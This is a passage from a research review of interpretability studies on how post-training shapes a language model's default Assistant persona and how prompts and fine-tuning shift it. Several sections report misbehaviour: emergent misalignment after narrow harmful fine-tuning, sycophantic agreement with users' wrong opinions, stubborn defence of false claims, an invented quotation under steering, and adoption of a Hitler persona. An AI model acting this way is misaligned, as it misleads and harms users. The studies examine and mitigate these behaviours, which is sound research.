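To learn whether the axis predates post-training, Lu and colleagues first gave the base version of Gemma replies written by the post-trained version. The principal components were nearly identical in the two models. But the base model only read the replies, so this shows that it distinguishes the same kinds of text, not that it has a default character. In a more informative second test, they added the axis from the post-trained models to base versions of Gemma and Llama while these completed sentences such as "My job is to". The base models then described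 therapists and consultants more often, and religious callings less often. So a similar direction seems to have separated helpful professionals from other characters before post-training, and to have gained associations such as being an AI later.

### How firmly the default holds

A model can move away from its default without anyone asking it to. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The activations stayed near the Assistant end of the axis when the subject was coding or writing, but moved away from it when the user confided emotional troubles or pressed the model about its own nature. A numerical summary of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. The models seem to have responded mainly to the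 latest message, although that message depended on the conversation so far.

Coding may be less safe than these conversations suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models in long coding-agent sessions and found substantial persona changes in some of them, though a single reminder largely restored the usual manner. It scored replies with a judge model and did not measure activations, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

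Lu and colleagues also tried to hold the default in place with *activation capping*. If v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one and τ is a chosen minimum, they replaced each activation h with

h′ = h − v · min(v·h − τ, 0).

Suppose τ is 2. If an activation's score along the axis is 0.5, the formula adds 1.5 units of v to raise the score to 2. If the score is 3, the formula leaves the activation unchanged. Unlike ordinary steering, capping therefore has no effect while the model is behaving as usual.

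Lu and colleagues applied capping to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, and set the threshold τ at the 25th percentile of the scores in their collection of replies. Without capping, prompts that told the models to play harmful characters got harmful replies 65% to 89% of the time across the three models. Capping cut that rate by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks, which covered instruction following, general knowledge, arithmetic and emotional intelligence. Some scores rose slightly. These figures probably overstate the benefit a little, because the researchers used the same tests to choose the layers and the threshold.

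The benchmarks also don't test for the most important drawback here, that a capped model may no longer adapt to a role or relationship the user has good reason to describe. Lu and colleagues note that "angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the Assistant, though the demon gives more harmful replies. A cap on distance would restrain both, but perhaps not completely. In one conversation, some of the role's influence evidently survived the cap, because capped Qwen still accepted the role of a broker in inside information, although it steered the user toward legitimate alternatives or refused.

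### What a role leaves in place

An average can hide which parts of the default a role removes and which it keeps. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to examine individual features of the post-trained Gemma 3 4B. They compared its default replies with its replies in four assigned roles (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and with stories it wrote about other characters.

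| Features present in both settings | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default and assigned roles | 30 | 44 | 24 |
| Default and stories | 1 | 7 | 4 |

Some features associated with the default could return the model to the Assistant persona even after it had begun speaking in character. Danilov and colleagues conclude that a model playing a role keeps a core of Assistant features and adds the character's style and subject matter to them. If so, the default and the context are partly separate, because both are present at once.

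Part of the overlap may arise because the default and role-play conditions used mostly the same emotional messages from users, whereas the story requests were different. A feature that responds to an upset user would count as shared between the default and the roles even if it had nothing to do with the Assistant. Still, the steering results suggest that some shared features belong to the default. If a role weakens some of these features and adds new ones, that is compatible with the single line that Lu and colleagues found, because the average change is still one vector.

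### Political neutrality before and after training

Comparing a post-trained model with its base version shows what training changed. Tam did this in *The Neutral Mask* with Llama 3.1 8B, using the partisan direction described earlier. The 84 prompts were mostly unfinished sentences on political, historical, scientific and everyday subjects, such as "Abortion access in America should be". For each prompt, Tam calculated a partisan score from the residual stream at layer 18.

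| | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest score | −0.500 and 1.253 | −0.011 and 0.388 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 0.235 | 0.07 |
| Different autoencoder features active across all prompts | 706 | 244 |
| Five features for partisan policy content | Active on some prompts | Inactive on all prompts |

The replies changed too. The base model completed "The Heritage Foundation promotes" in the conservative think tank's own voice, praising free enterprise and limited government. The post-trained model explained what the foundation is and listed its positions. Meta's post-training used SFT, rejection sampling and DPO, so we can't tell from this comparison what reinforcement learning would have done, or which of the three methods caused the change.

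Post-training seems to create the default partly by adding something to the model, as well as by removing something. On 83 of the 84 prompts, the feature that contributed most to the post-trained model's partisan score was one that responds to formal writing with numbered points and cited sources. It counted as slightly Republican only because Republican members of Congress used that format more in the tweets Tam used to train the autoencoder. Otherwise, the feature seems to reflect the model's trained style.

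Tam then added individual features to the activations of both models while they completed 12 of the prompts. On a prompt about federal diversity programs, adding a feature for attacks on the Biden administration made the base model call the programs "a joke", while the post-trained model kept describing their purpose. Yet the partisan scores of both models rose by the same amount, 1.46 on average. Tam concludes that post-training left the partisan structure in place but cut the causal pathway from it to the text.

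### Is the pathway severed?

The equal score shifts are not evidence for this. If w is the partisan direction, d the feature's direction and α the strength of steering, the change in score is

(h + αd)·w − h·w = α(d·w).

The shift of 1.46 doesn't depend on the model's own activation, h, so a network with random weights would show the same shift. Tam points out that the shift depends only on the two directions, but still takes it to show that the post-trained model's representation responds to steering.

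The narrower spread of scores is also hard to interpret. Tam found the partisan direction using the post-trained model and warns that the base model's scores may not measure partisanship at all. The narrowing may also have little to do with politics. The number of different active features fell by 65%, so the activations probably became more alike in many respects. A comparison with control directions would show whether scores narrowed more along the partisan direction than along others.

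The prompt's format could have helped bring the scores closer together. The post-trained model tended to restart a sentence instead of finishing it, as models do when they receive text as a user's message in a chat. Given "Medicare for All would", for example, it wrote "Medicare for All is a proposed healthcare reform". If the scores came from the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, that token was the same marker every time, which would make the scores more similar.

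The post-trained model also still has the five policy features. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026), an earlier paper that studied only the post-trained model, found that they respond strongly to partisan tweets by members of Congress. It seems that the model still represents partisan content it reads, but that a neutral half-sentence doesn't activate those features.

The earlier paper also contains the most direct evidence against a severed pathway. Tam steered the post-trained model along the whole partisan direction on 150 prompts, with a push of 15% to 30% of the activation's length. When steered left, the model wrote that Medicare for All would give every American comprehensive insurance. When steered right, it called the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed an apparently invented quotation to a Republican congressman. *The Neutral Mask* cites these results as a sign that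 the model's neutrality is fragile, but they also show that a pathway from the partisan direction to the text survived post-training. The evidence for a severed pathway is therefore limited to a few individual features that no longer changed the text at the strengths tested.

Even that may not require a severed pathway. Suppose steering adds 2 to the log-odds of a partisan reply in both models. If the base model starts at 0, the probability of such a reply rises from 50% to 88%. If post-training has moved the other model's starting point to −5, the same steering raises the probability from 0.7% to 4.7%. With a dozen prompts, the first change would be obvious, but the second would probably go unnoticed. The feature would have the same effect on the log-odds in both models, but the post-trained model's default would outweigh it. Stronger steering should then work, as it did in the earlier paper.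 Measuring the probabilities of prepared partisan and neutral replies, as in the complete experiment, would help to show whether the pathway is severed or only outweighed.

### New features or old ones?

Tam's autoencoder was trained on congressional tweets, so it was poorly suited to finding other changes from post-training. A crosscoder can find a wider range of changes because it learns one dictionary for both the base and chat models. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The standard design produced 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model.

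They checked each one by asking how far they would have to scale it to best explain each model's activations:

ν = β_base / β_chat,

where the β's are the best scales. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. Refined versions of this ratio showed that most of the 3,176 features were not specific to the chat model after all. In some cases, the penalty on feature strength had erased the base model's version. In others, the dictionary had described the same content in the base model with different features.

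A second design, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and doesn't penalize strength, largely avoided the problem. It found many features that were specific to the chat model and easy to interpret. Some responded to harmful requests, one to false claims by the user, and another to questions about the model's own feelings. This last feature fired about four times as strongly on "When were you scared?" as on "When are people scared?".

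To test whether such features matter, Minder, Dumas and colleagues took the base model's middle-layer activations, added some of the chat model's features, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They measured how far the resulting predictions were from the intact chat model's near the start of a reply. The more chat-specific half of the top 3,176 features closed 50% of the gap, while the less specific half closed 6%. The whole dictionary closed 78% of the gap near the start but only 59% over full replies, so it captured how the chat model begins an answer better than how it continues one.

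About 40% of the chat-only features fired mainly on the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Using the chat model's activations at these markers alone, and the base model's everywhere else, worked at least as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the features. These markers are the closest these comparisons come to locating the default, but the default isn't separate from the context there. The last markers come after the user's whole message, so attention heads can also bring information about the colleague to them, and the default and the context may combine there.

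A crosscoder also can't show whether post-training created a feature or made an existing one activate in new circumstances, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues acknowledge. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves part of the dictionary for each model, which makes features exclusive to one model easier to find but doesn't show whether post-training created them.

### What pretraining supplies

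In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) from 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Adding directions from early in pretraining to the finished chat model still increased the corresponding trait.

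SFT reduced the effect of the impolite direction, the trait closest to our example, but didn't remove it. The sycophantic and evil directions weakened only with DPO, and a final stage of reinforcement learning on checkable problems changed little. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training strengthens or weakens traits that pretraining has already produced. However, the earliest directions had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones, so no single fixed direction persisted throughout training. A model can also respond to a vector that it doesn't normally use, so successful steering doesn't prove that the default depends on these directions.

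Sycophancy also makes it harder to argue that a default has its own location in the model. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, studied questions that a model answers correctly until the user states a wrong opinion. In the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, the opinion begins to affect the last token of the prompt around layer 12, but the model retrieves an answer only from layer 17 onward. A small set of early attention heads carries the opinion. Removing them prevented most of the sycophantic answers and barely affected accuracy when the user gave no opinion. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, more heads carried the opinion.

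Here the model's default of agreeing with the user is a strong response to one kind of context, an opinion in the prompt. Without an opinion, the model has nothing to agree with. A researcher can separate this default from the model's factual knowledge, but separating it from the model's responsiveness to the user makes little sense, because removing one removes the other. Gentleness is different, since the model can be gentle about a draft whether or not the user says anything about the reader.

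The reuse of existing structure in OLMo 3 fits the earlier finding that DPO for factual grounding relied on heads and a direction that were already present. But there is evidence that post-training can also add substantial new abilities. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model that had skipped pretraining reached 51% on a coding benchmark through SFT alone, compared with 60% for a model of the same size with full pretraining. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) finds that skills which pretraining leaves weak are hard to add later unless fine-tuning lasts about as long as pretraining did. These findings may be compatible, because SFT on enough data amounts to more pretraining. Both concern difficult skills, however. Making a model's criticism gentle by default requires much less, because the base model has seen plenty of blunt and gentle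 criticism and can already write either.

### From representation to answer

Post-training can reuse a representation and still greatly change how the model gets from it to an answer. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) measured both the representations and the answers of six base models and their post-trained versions. One task was to judge whether a human or an AI had written a German text. Probes on the activations separated the two kinds of text well in every model, but the models' own answers were often near chance and sometimes reliably backward, with human texts getting the higher probability of being AI-written. Post-training made these answers worse on average. Another task was to judge whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes separated true from false almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered poorly, and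 post-training corrected their answers.

Laubrock describes this as a change in *readout*, the step from what a model represents to what it answers. We might expect such a change to sit in the last layers, but it didn't. For two model families, Laubrock combined the early layers of one checkpoint with the later layers of another and measured how well the hybrid told human from AI textbook summaries. The measure, d′, is 0 at chance and negative when the judgments are backward. These are the results for Apertus 1.5 8B, which has 32 layers:

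| First 8 layers | Other 24 layers | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.43 |
| SFT | SFT | −0.04 |
| Base | SFT | 0.59 |
| SFT | Base | −0.50 |

The early layers determined the outcome. Both hybrids fell outside the range of the two intact models, so mixing checkpoints may have disturbed the judgment in other ways, but OLMo 2 showed a similar pattern on these texts. Laubrock then swapped activations only at selected tokens. From the middle layers onward, the change transferred with the activations at the tokens after the text, which held the question and the cue for an answer, and not with those at the text's own tokens. This agrees with the crosscoder results on the markers between turns. Most of the change appeared with SFT, and later stages added little. But the evil and sycophantic traits in OLMo 3 weakened only with DPO, so defaults probably do not all form at a single stage.

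Laubrock also ran something very close to the two-by-two comparison of training and context. Some prompts stated that 20% of the texts were AI-written and others stated 80%. The odds of AI authorship are 1 to 4 in the first case and 4 to 1 in the second, so a judge who takes the figure at face value should shift its log-odds by

ln 4 − ln(1/4) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77.

The base models shifted by 0.18 to 1.40. After post-training, five of the six shifted by 3.67 to 10.93, which is more than the figure justified. The sixth, OLMo 3 Think, shifted by about 1.2 both before and after. So in five families, post-training had a large interaction with the prompt, making the models respond more to the information in it.

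Part of this was a change of scale, because the post-trained models gave more extreme log-odds to everything, including the texts themselves. Relative to the spread between texts, the effect of the stated figure grew in five families and shrank in OLMo 3 Think. The wording also mattered. When the prompt gave the share of human texts first, the shift in the post-trained Gemma 3 4B fell from 10.65 to 5.61, and OLMo 2 no longer showed an increase relative to the spread. Still, these results count against the idea that post-training generally weakens the effect of context. They don't settle the case of the gentle reviewer, because a request for bluntness, unlike a stated percentage, opposes something that post-training rewarded.

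## Do prompts and fine-tuning move the same representations?

The evidence suggests that prompts and fine-tuning change some of the same representations, but not all. A developer who wants a blunt reviewer can ask for one in the prompt or fine-tune the model on blunt reviews, and the replies may look alike either way. If both methods also change the same representation, then it probably encodes both the trained default and the situation described in the prompt, and removing one could remove the other. Some fine-tuning does change a model in much the way a prompt does. But a prompted trait depends on the model attending to the prompt as it writes, and some training changes things that no tested prompt has changed.

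### One direction, two routes

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to measure the effects of prompting and fine-tuning on the same scale. A persona vector is the difference in a model's average activations between prompts that call for a trait, such as sycophancy, and prompts that call for its opposite. Researchers can then measure how far a new prompt or fine-tuning shifts the model's activations in that direction.

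The persona vector comes from prompts, so if fine-tuning moves activations along it, training has changed something that prompts also change. The two changes can still differ in other directions. Suppose the residual stream has three entries and the persona vector points along the first. A prompt changes the stream by (2, 1, 0) and fine-tuning changes it by (2, 0, 5). Both move the stream by 2 along the persona vector, but the cosine between the two changes is only 0.33.

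A persona vector may also miss much of what a prompt does. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, used the same recipe to extract vectors for 50 behaviors from Llama 3.1 8B. They then compared steering with simply telling the model who to be, and had a judge model score how strongly the replies expressed each behavior, from 0 to 100:

| Kind of behavior | Steering | Prompting |
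|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as agreeableness | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviors, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

A single direction seems to be enough for a disposition but not for an identity that depends on specific knowledge. Gentleness is more like a disposition, so a persona vector might capture it fairly well. But steering also made replies less relevant to the question, with relevance averaging 44, compared with about 80 under prompting. The vector and the prompt therefore had different effects even where the trait scores matched.

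### Why similar activations are weak evidence

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, compared whole activations. They used SFT to train ten copies of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, each on 10,000 dialogues showing a high or low level of one of five personality traits. (Their "personality vectors" are differences in weights between a copy and the original model, not directions in activation space.) They then gave a personality questionnaire to each copy and to the original model with a prompt describing the trait. The cosine similarity between the fine-tuned and prompted models' activations was above 0.90 in every layer. Sun and colleagues conclude that prompting and fine-tuning bring out closely aligned traits.

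However, activations can have a high cosine similarity just because they share a large component that has nothing to do with the trait. Suppose every activation has 10 in its first entry. The prompt adds 3 to the second entry and fine-tuning adds 3 to the third, which gives (10, 3, 0) and (10, 0, 3). Their cosine similarity is

100 / 109 ≈ 0.92,

even though the two changes are at right angles. If we first subtract the starting activation, (10, 0, 0), the similarity drops to zero. Usama and Chang found something similar in practice. Across their system prompts, the cosine similarity of whole activations had a correlation of just 0.03 with CKA, their measure of how much a prompt rearranges the relations between tokens.

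The starting model without a personality prompt is a more useful comparison. Its similarity to the fine-tuned copies fell steadily in deeper layers. If the prompt closed part of that gap, then prompting and fine-tuning have some effect in common, though it might not be the trait. The ten weight differences all had cosines above 0.3 with one another, even those for opposite traits, probably because all ten copies had trained on the same style of conversation.

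Subtracting these differences from the starting model gives similar evidence. When Sun and colleagues subtracted the difference for high agreeableness, the model's agreeableness score fell from 4.24 to 2.60 out of 5, as expected. Subtracting the difference for *low* agreeableness should have raised the score, but it fell to 3.60. A good control for the 0.90 similarity would compare a model prompted to be agreeable with a copy trained to be disagreeable. If those two are just as similar, we can't learn anything about agreeableness from the 0.90.

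### Does a role change what the model represents as true?

When a model plays Charles Darwin, it asserts things that Darwin believed and that we now know to be false. Sturgeon and colleagues asked whether the model also comes to represent those things as true. They tracked this single property instead of comparing whole activations.

Researchers gave the post-trained version of Llama 3.3 70B a set of 15 personas, ten historical figures and five generic characters such as a 1930s radio engineer. For each persona, they used 120 false statements the persona would have believed and 120 false statements on similar topics that it would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed that the "luminiferous aether" transmits light waves. If a role changes only what the model says, a truth probe should still classify both sets as false. If it changes what the model represents as true, the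 probe should start to score the first set as truer than the second.

The researchers induced each persona in four ways:

- A system prompt described the character's identity, era, knowledge and manner of speaking.
- Up to 32 questions and answers in the prompt gave facts about the character's life without naming the character. This is *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in the prompt.
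- SFT trained the model on 300 answers written in character.
- Character training used DPO to favor replies that fit a short description of the character, followed by SFT on the character's descriptions of itself.

The system prompt and SFT both produced the intended behavior almost every time. When asked questions such as what their name was, the models gave the persona's identity in 100% of answers with the system prompt and 98.4% after SFT. With 32 facts in the prompt, they did so about half the time.

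A persona prompt lowered the truth probe's raw score for every kind of statement, even plain truths. Scores for the persona's false beliefs fell by less than scores for falsehoods it would have rejected. At layer 56, the difference was 0.86 with a system prompt and 0.93 after SFT. Neither method made the persona's false beliefs score as high as truths. On a scale where known falsehoods average 0 and known truths average 1, SFT raised these false beliefs by only 0.05, to 0.43, while truths that the persona would have accepted scored 0.86.

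Prompting and SFT look similar on this test, and both leave the representation of truth largely intact. But Sturgeon and colleagues kept the persona's system prompt in place when they tested the fine-tuned models, so the 0.93 includes any effect of the prompt. The similarity may mean that SFT added little to the prompt's effect, rather than that each method produces the same effect independently.

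Part of the effect of the in-context facts also depended little on which persona they described. In layer 30 of Llama, facts about the right persona produced a difference of 0.88, compared with 0.67 for facts about the other personas and 0.33 for encyclopedia-style facts about unrelated subjects. In the smaller Qwen 3 8B, only facts about the right persona had a positive effect.

A model can argue for the aether without representing it as real, possibly because it represents what a character would say separately from what is true. A probe distinguished the two kinds of false statement with 95.2% accuracy, and its direction had a cosine of −0.003 with the truth direction. However, the statements themselves differ, so the probe may have detected old scientific theories, whichever character the model was playing.

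This result also doesn't settle the case of the gentle reviewer. Prompting and fine-tuning can both leave the representation of truth unchanged and still change tone through different representations. We would also expect a role to change manner but not the representation of truth, because an actor has to know the facts to know which ones the character gets wrong.

### Training that goes further

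Character training had a larger effect than ordinary SFT. So did training that causes *emergent misalignment*, which is broad bad behavior after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. After Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama on bad medical advice, 6% of its answers to unrelated open-ended questions were misaligned, up from none.

They also tested how firmly the models held to false claims. In one test, they put a claim in the model's earlier turn, then had the user reply, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

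| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift in truth score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on a persona | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The shifts of 0.124 for character training and 0.28 for the misaligned model aren't directly comparable. The first is measured at layer 30 and is the rise for the persona's false beliefs minus the rise for other falsehoods. The second is measured at layer 56 and is the rise for statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, with nothing subtracted. At layer 56, the difference for character training was 0.201. Ordinary factual falsehoods hardly moved in the misaligned model, so subtracting their shift would leave its figure at about 0.27. The effects of the two kinds of training are therefore closer in size than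 0.124 and 0.28.

The choice of probe also matters, because both kinds of training rotated the truth direction. At layer 56, the shift from character training was only 0.04 with the original probe and scale, but 0.39 with the original direction and a scale reset for the trained model. The shift was positive each time, but its size depends heavily on how we measure it.

The amount of training doesn't seem to explain why bad advice had more effect. In a separate comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues trained one model on bad medical advice and another on answers in the voice of the mathematician Ada Lovelace, using the same recipe and 7,049 examples for each. The truth scores of the relevant falsehoods rose by 0.44 with the bad advice and by 0.17 with the Lovelace answers. This control covers only one persona, and the two models were tested on different statements. A more informative test would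 *prompt* Llama to play a villain and then measure the truth scores of the statements about atrocities. Without it, we can't tell whether the larger shift comes from changing the weights or from the kind of character involved.

The challenge test also partly measures a model's general tendency to stick to its claims. When challenged, the misaligned models kept asserting false claims of every kind, including simple geography errors whose truth scores had barely changed. By contrast, the persona models trained with SFT often withdrew a claim while staying in character, as a polite Victorian naturalist might.

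These results suggest that the effect depends on the kind of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on three hundred in-character answers changed truth scores about as little as a prompt did, while DPO on a character description changed them more. A gentle default from large-scale post-training may resemble the result of character training more than that of the small SFT runs, since DPO and RLHF reward a manner across many subjects. If so, the close match between prompts and light SFT is weaker evidence about that default.

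### How a prompted role reaches the reply

A prompted role starts from particular words in the prompt. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) gave Llama 3.2 1B multiple-choice questions under system prompts that differed by one word, such as "good student" and "bad student". They selected questions that the model got right with one persona and wrong with the other, and patched activations between the two runs.

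The early layers' token-by-token processing and the middle layers' attention heads mattered most. In the first layer, patching just the persona word had nearly the same effect as patching every token. Poonia and Jain infer that early layers compute what the word implies about the persona, and that attention heads in the middle layers then use this to shape the answer. But the behavioral difference they traced was small. On average, a negative persona lowered the probability of the right answer by about a quarter of a percentage point compared with a positive one.

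Xu found that the model continues to depend on the persona's description while it writes. In one experiment on Gemma 2 2B, Xu replaced the description with "a thoughtful person" and inserted, at the last prompt token, the activation predicted for the full prompt. If that activation carried the whole persona, the next ten tokens should have closely matched the full prompt's output. Their median KL divergence from that output fell only from 3.05 to 2.84. Inserting the real activation from the full prompt lowered it only to 2.64, and inserting predictions at several layers did not help.

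The reverse experiment gave a matching result. Xu looked for words typical of each persona, such as "scalability" for an engineer, in continuations of 80 tokens:

| Condition | Continuations with a typical word |
|---|---|
| Full prompt | 16 of 24 |
| Full prompt, with the persona's effect subtracted at the last prompt token | 15 of 24 |
| No persona in the prompt | 1 of 24 |

Subtracting the persona at one token made almost no difference, because attention heads could still retrieve it from the description. A fine-tuned trait doesn't need a description, since the changed weights affect every token. The line about the colleague and the gentle default therefore enter the computation differently. But once a head has written the colleague's wish into the residual stream, the wish could lie along the same direction that the default uses.

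The share of layers that a prompt changes doesn't settle this either. Using their CKA threshold, Usama and Chang found that prompting a model to act as a Shakespearean actor changed 61% of layers on average, compared with 48% for a grumpy old man and 36% for a kindergarten teacher. They suggest that roles further from the model's usual manner change more of the network. That is plausible, since a kindergarten teacher is patient and encouraging, as the model already is. But a Python programmer also seems close to the model's usual manner, and that prompt changed 54.5% of layers. There were also only four persona prompts. The model mattered at least as much as the role, with persona prompts changing 33% of layers in Qwen 2.5 72B and 81.5% in Llama 3.1 70B.

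Usama and Chang didn't test fine-tuned personas, so we have no layer profiles from training to compare with these. Matching profiles would be weak evidence that prompts and fine-tuning move the same representations, because even prompts that ask for opposite behavior can have matching profiles. Safety instructions and an instruction saying that the model had no restrictions changed almost exactly the same layers by the same amounts, with an average correlation of 0.997.

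### The same examples in the prompt or the weights

Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*. They gave Llama 3 8B identical examples of a toy task, in the same order, either in the prompt or through SFT. Each example was a pair of whole numbers below 100 with one of two nonsense labels, "Baz" or "Rud". A straight line separates the labels when the pairs are plotted as points on a square, and the model had to learn where that line runs. It received up to 200 examples per label.

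SFT and in-context learning reached similar accuracy on new pairs, but the activations at the end of the prompt were very different. After SFT, the activations from the middle layers on clustered in two opposite directions, one for each label, and most other differences between the pairs faded. With the examples in the prompt, the activations still reflected the particular numbers in every layer. Qwen 3 8B showed the same contrast. Low-rank adaptation, which fine-tunes a model by training a small addition to its weights, produced weaker clustering, but the activations were still much more like those from SFT than those from in-context learning.

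Prompting and fine-tuning also led to different mistakes. With examples in the prompt, the model tended to classify by which number was larger, even when the true line had a different slope. When the examples strictly alternated between the two labels, it ignored the numbers and continued the pattern. Confavreux and colleagues conclude that in-context learning relies more on tendencies from pretraining, while SFT suppresses features irrelevant to the task.

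If SFT on gentle feedback worked like this, it could blur the differences between readers that the line about the colleague is meant to bring out. But the toy task rewards a model for discarding everything except the label. Post-training covers many kinds of requests, and a model that stopped distinguishing between them would do badly. The experiment better supports the claim that models can perform equally well with different representations than the claim that post-training erases social detail.

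### Selecting a character

One theory implies that prompting and fine-tuning do much the same thing. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a prompt and a training example are both evidence about which character is speaking. The theory fits well with the finding that prompted roles differ mainly along a direction leading to the Assistant.

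Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalization*, offer some of the most striking support. They put harmless facts about Adolf Hitler's life into the prompt of Llama 3.3 70B, as questions and answers that never gave his name. After about six facts, the model identified itself as Hitler half the time. Its answers to unrelated questions also became much less aligned. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 90 such facts had the same kind of effect. Berczi and colleagues propose that both routes add to a single quantity:

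log-odds of the persona = prior + shift from fine-tuning + shift from the prompt.

This is the case of zero interaction described earlier. To test it, researchers tried to undo the fine-tuned persona by putting examples of ordinary assistant answers in the prompt. The examples recovered 68% of the lost alignment after two passes through the training data, but only 14% after five. The prompt could still have had the same effect on the log-odds in both cases. The fine-tuned models gave Hitler's identity 71% of the time after two passes and 99% after five. If the examples subtracted 2 from the log-odds each time, the first figure would drop to 25% and the second only to 93%.

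Another result from Berczi and colleagues doesn't fit a single sum. They trained GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona only when a question carried a certain tag. Assistant-style examples with the tag cut the persona's rate on tagged questions from 60% to 0%, but the same kind of examples without the tag raised it to 72%. They suggest that the model keeps separate odds for tagged and untagged text. If so, the prompt pushes against at least two defaults, and the format determines which applies.

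Prompts also can't always do what fine-tuning does. Earlier work had found that fine-tuning on outdated bird names can make a model answer like someone from the nineteenth century. Berczi and colleagues put up to 90 of these examples in the prompt and saw essentially no shift in persona, and they got the same result with two other datasets. They argue that examples in a prompt work only when they point to a character the model knows well, which would explain why the prompts failed but not why fine-tuning on the bird names worked.

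Harmful fine-tuning may even damage a model's ability to play different people. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) trained four models on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code. Each model then answered 30 questions about moral values in the role of 100 different people, ten times per question. GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings 19% of the time before this training, 48% after the secure code, and 73% after the insecure code. Across the four models, their measure of how consistent the answers were fell by an average of 60% after secure code and 75% after insecure code.

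They looked inside one of the models, Qwen3-235B, by prompting it with 1,000 personas and calculating how many directions the activations spread across. Their measure, the participation ratio, is

PR = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²,

where the λ's are the amounts of variation along each direction. Three directions with equal variation give a PR of 3. If the amounts are 10, 1 and 1, the PR is 144/102 ≈ 1.4. Moving every persona by the same vector doesn't change the PR, so a simple shift toward a villainous character should leave it alone. In the last layer, insecure code lowered the PR by 10.5%, about 7 percentage points worse than the change after secure code. Costa and Vicente conclude that harmful training does more than select a darker character, and that it also makes characters harder to tell apart.

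The evidence from inside the model is limited. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference from the control was only half a percentage point, and each kind of training was run once. The control training, on secure code, also made the same Qwen model's ordinary answers less coherent. Their coherence score dropped from 98.8 to 45.6 out of 100, lower than after training on insecure code.

Costa and Vicente's comparison with prompted villains is more persuasive. When they told the original models to play toxic characters, the models gave low ratings to caring for others and to fairness. The models trained on insecure code, with no character assigned, mostly rated these values highly, along with everything else. They also cite *Emergent misalignment is not magical* (2026), which finds that a prompt's distance from the fine-tuning data predicts harmful replies after training, but that this relationship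 changes when the prompt assigns an evil persona. So prompting a model to play a bad character and training it into bad behavior don't seem to have the same effect.

None of this refutes the Persona Selection Model, which says that post-training refines a character as well as selecting one. But if training can also make the model's characters less distinct from one another, or change what the model represents as true, then "selection" describes only part of what training does. Marks and colleagues leave open whether models will remain persona-like as developers scale up reinforcement learning.

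The theory also leaves part of the gentle reviewer's behavior unexplained. A user who asks for blunt notes for a colleague isn't asking the Assistant to become a different character, since even a kind person can be blunt with a friend who wants it. Selecting the Assistant would then not determine how the character's default manner combines with the colleague's wish.

### Which kinds of separation?

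The comparison between prompting and fine-tuning is most relevant to one of the four kinds of separation, *different components*. A model needs attention heads to retrieve a prompted role from the text, but it can express a fine-tuned default without those heads. At least the early steps should therefore be partly separate, even if both processes feed into the same later layers.

Work on persona vectors and the Assistant Axis suggests that prompts and fine-tuning move activations in overlapping directions, but nobody has made the decisive comparison for tone. A researcher would make the same starting model blunt in two ways, with a prompt alone and with fine-tuning alone, and measure the angle between the two changes in activations. Repeating this with an unrelated trait would show how much of any similarity is specific to bluntness.

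The truth probes show that a model's knowledge remains *decodable* while it plays a role. But knowledge is neither a trained default nor part of the social context, and a gentle default might not survive role-play as well. The questionnaire results are discouraging for *independent control*. Fine-tuning made the models express the personas in their prompts less steadily, and much of that loss appeared even when the training data was harmless.

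## How much context does it take to outweigh a trained default?

If a default and the context each add something to the log-odds of a behavior, as Berczi and colleagues proposed for personas, then enough context should outweigh any default. The amount needed depends on how strong the default is, how much each piece of context adds, and how quickly the effect of further pieces shrinks. A formula built from these quantities predicts very well how instruction-tuned models respond to examples in a prompt. Nobody seems to have fitted such a formula to descriptions of a social situation. A few sentences of such description can change a model's choice almost completely or hardly at all.

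### Context as evidence

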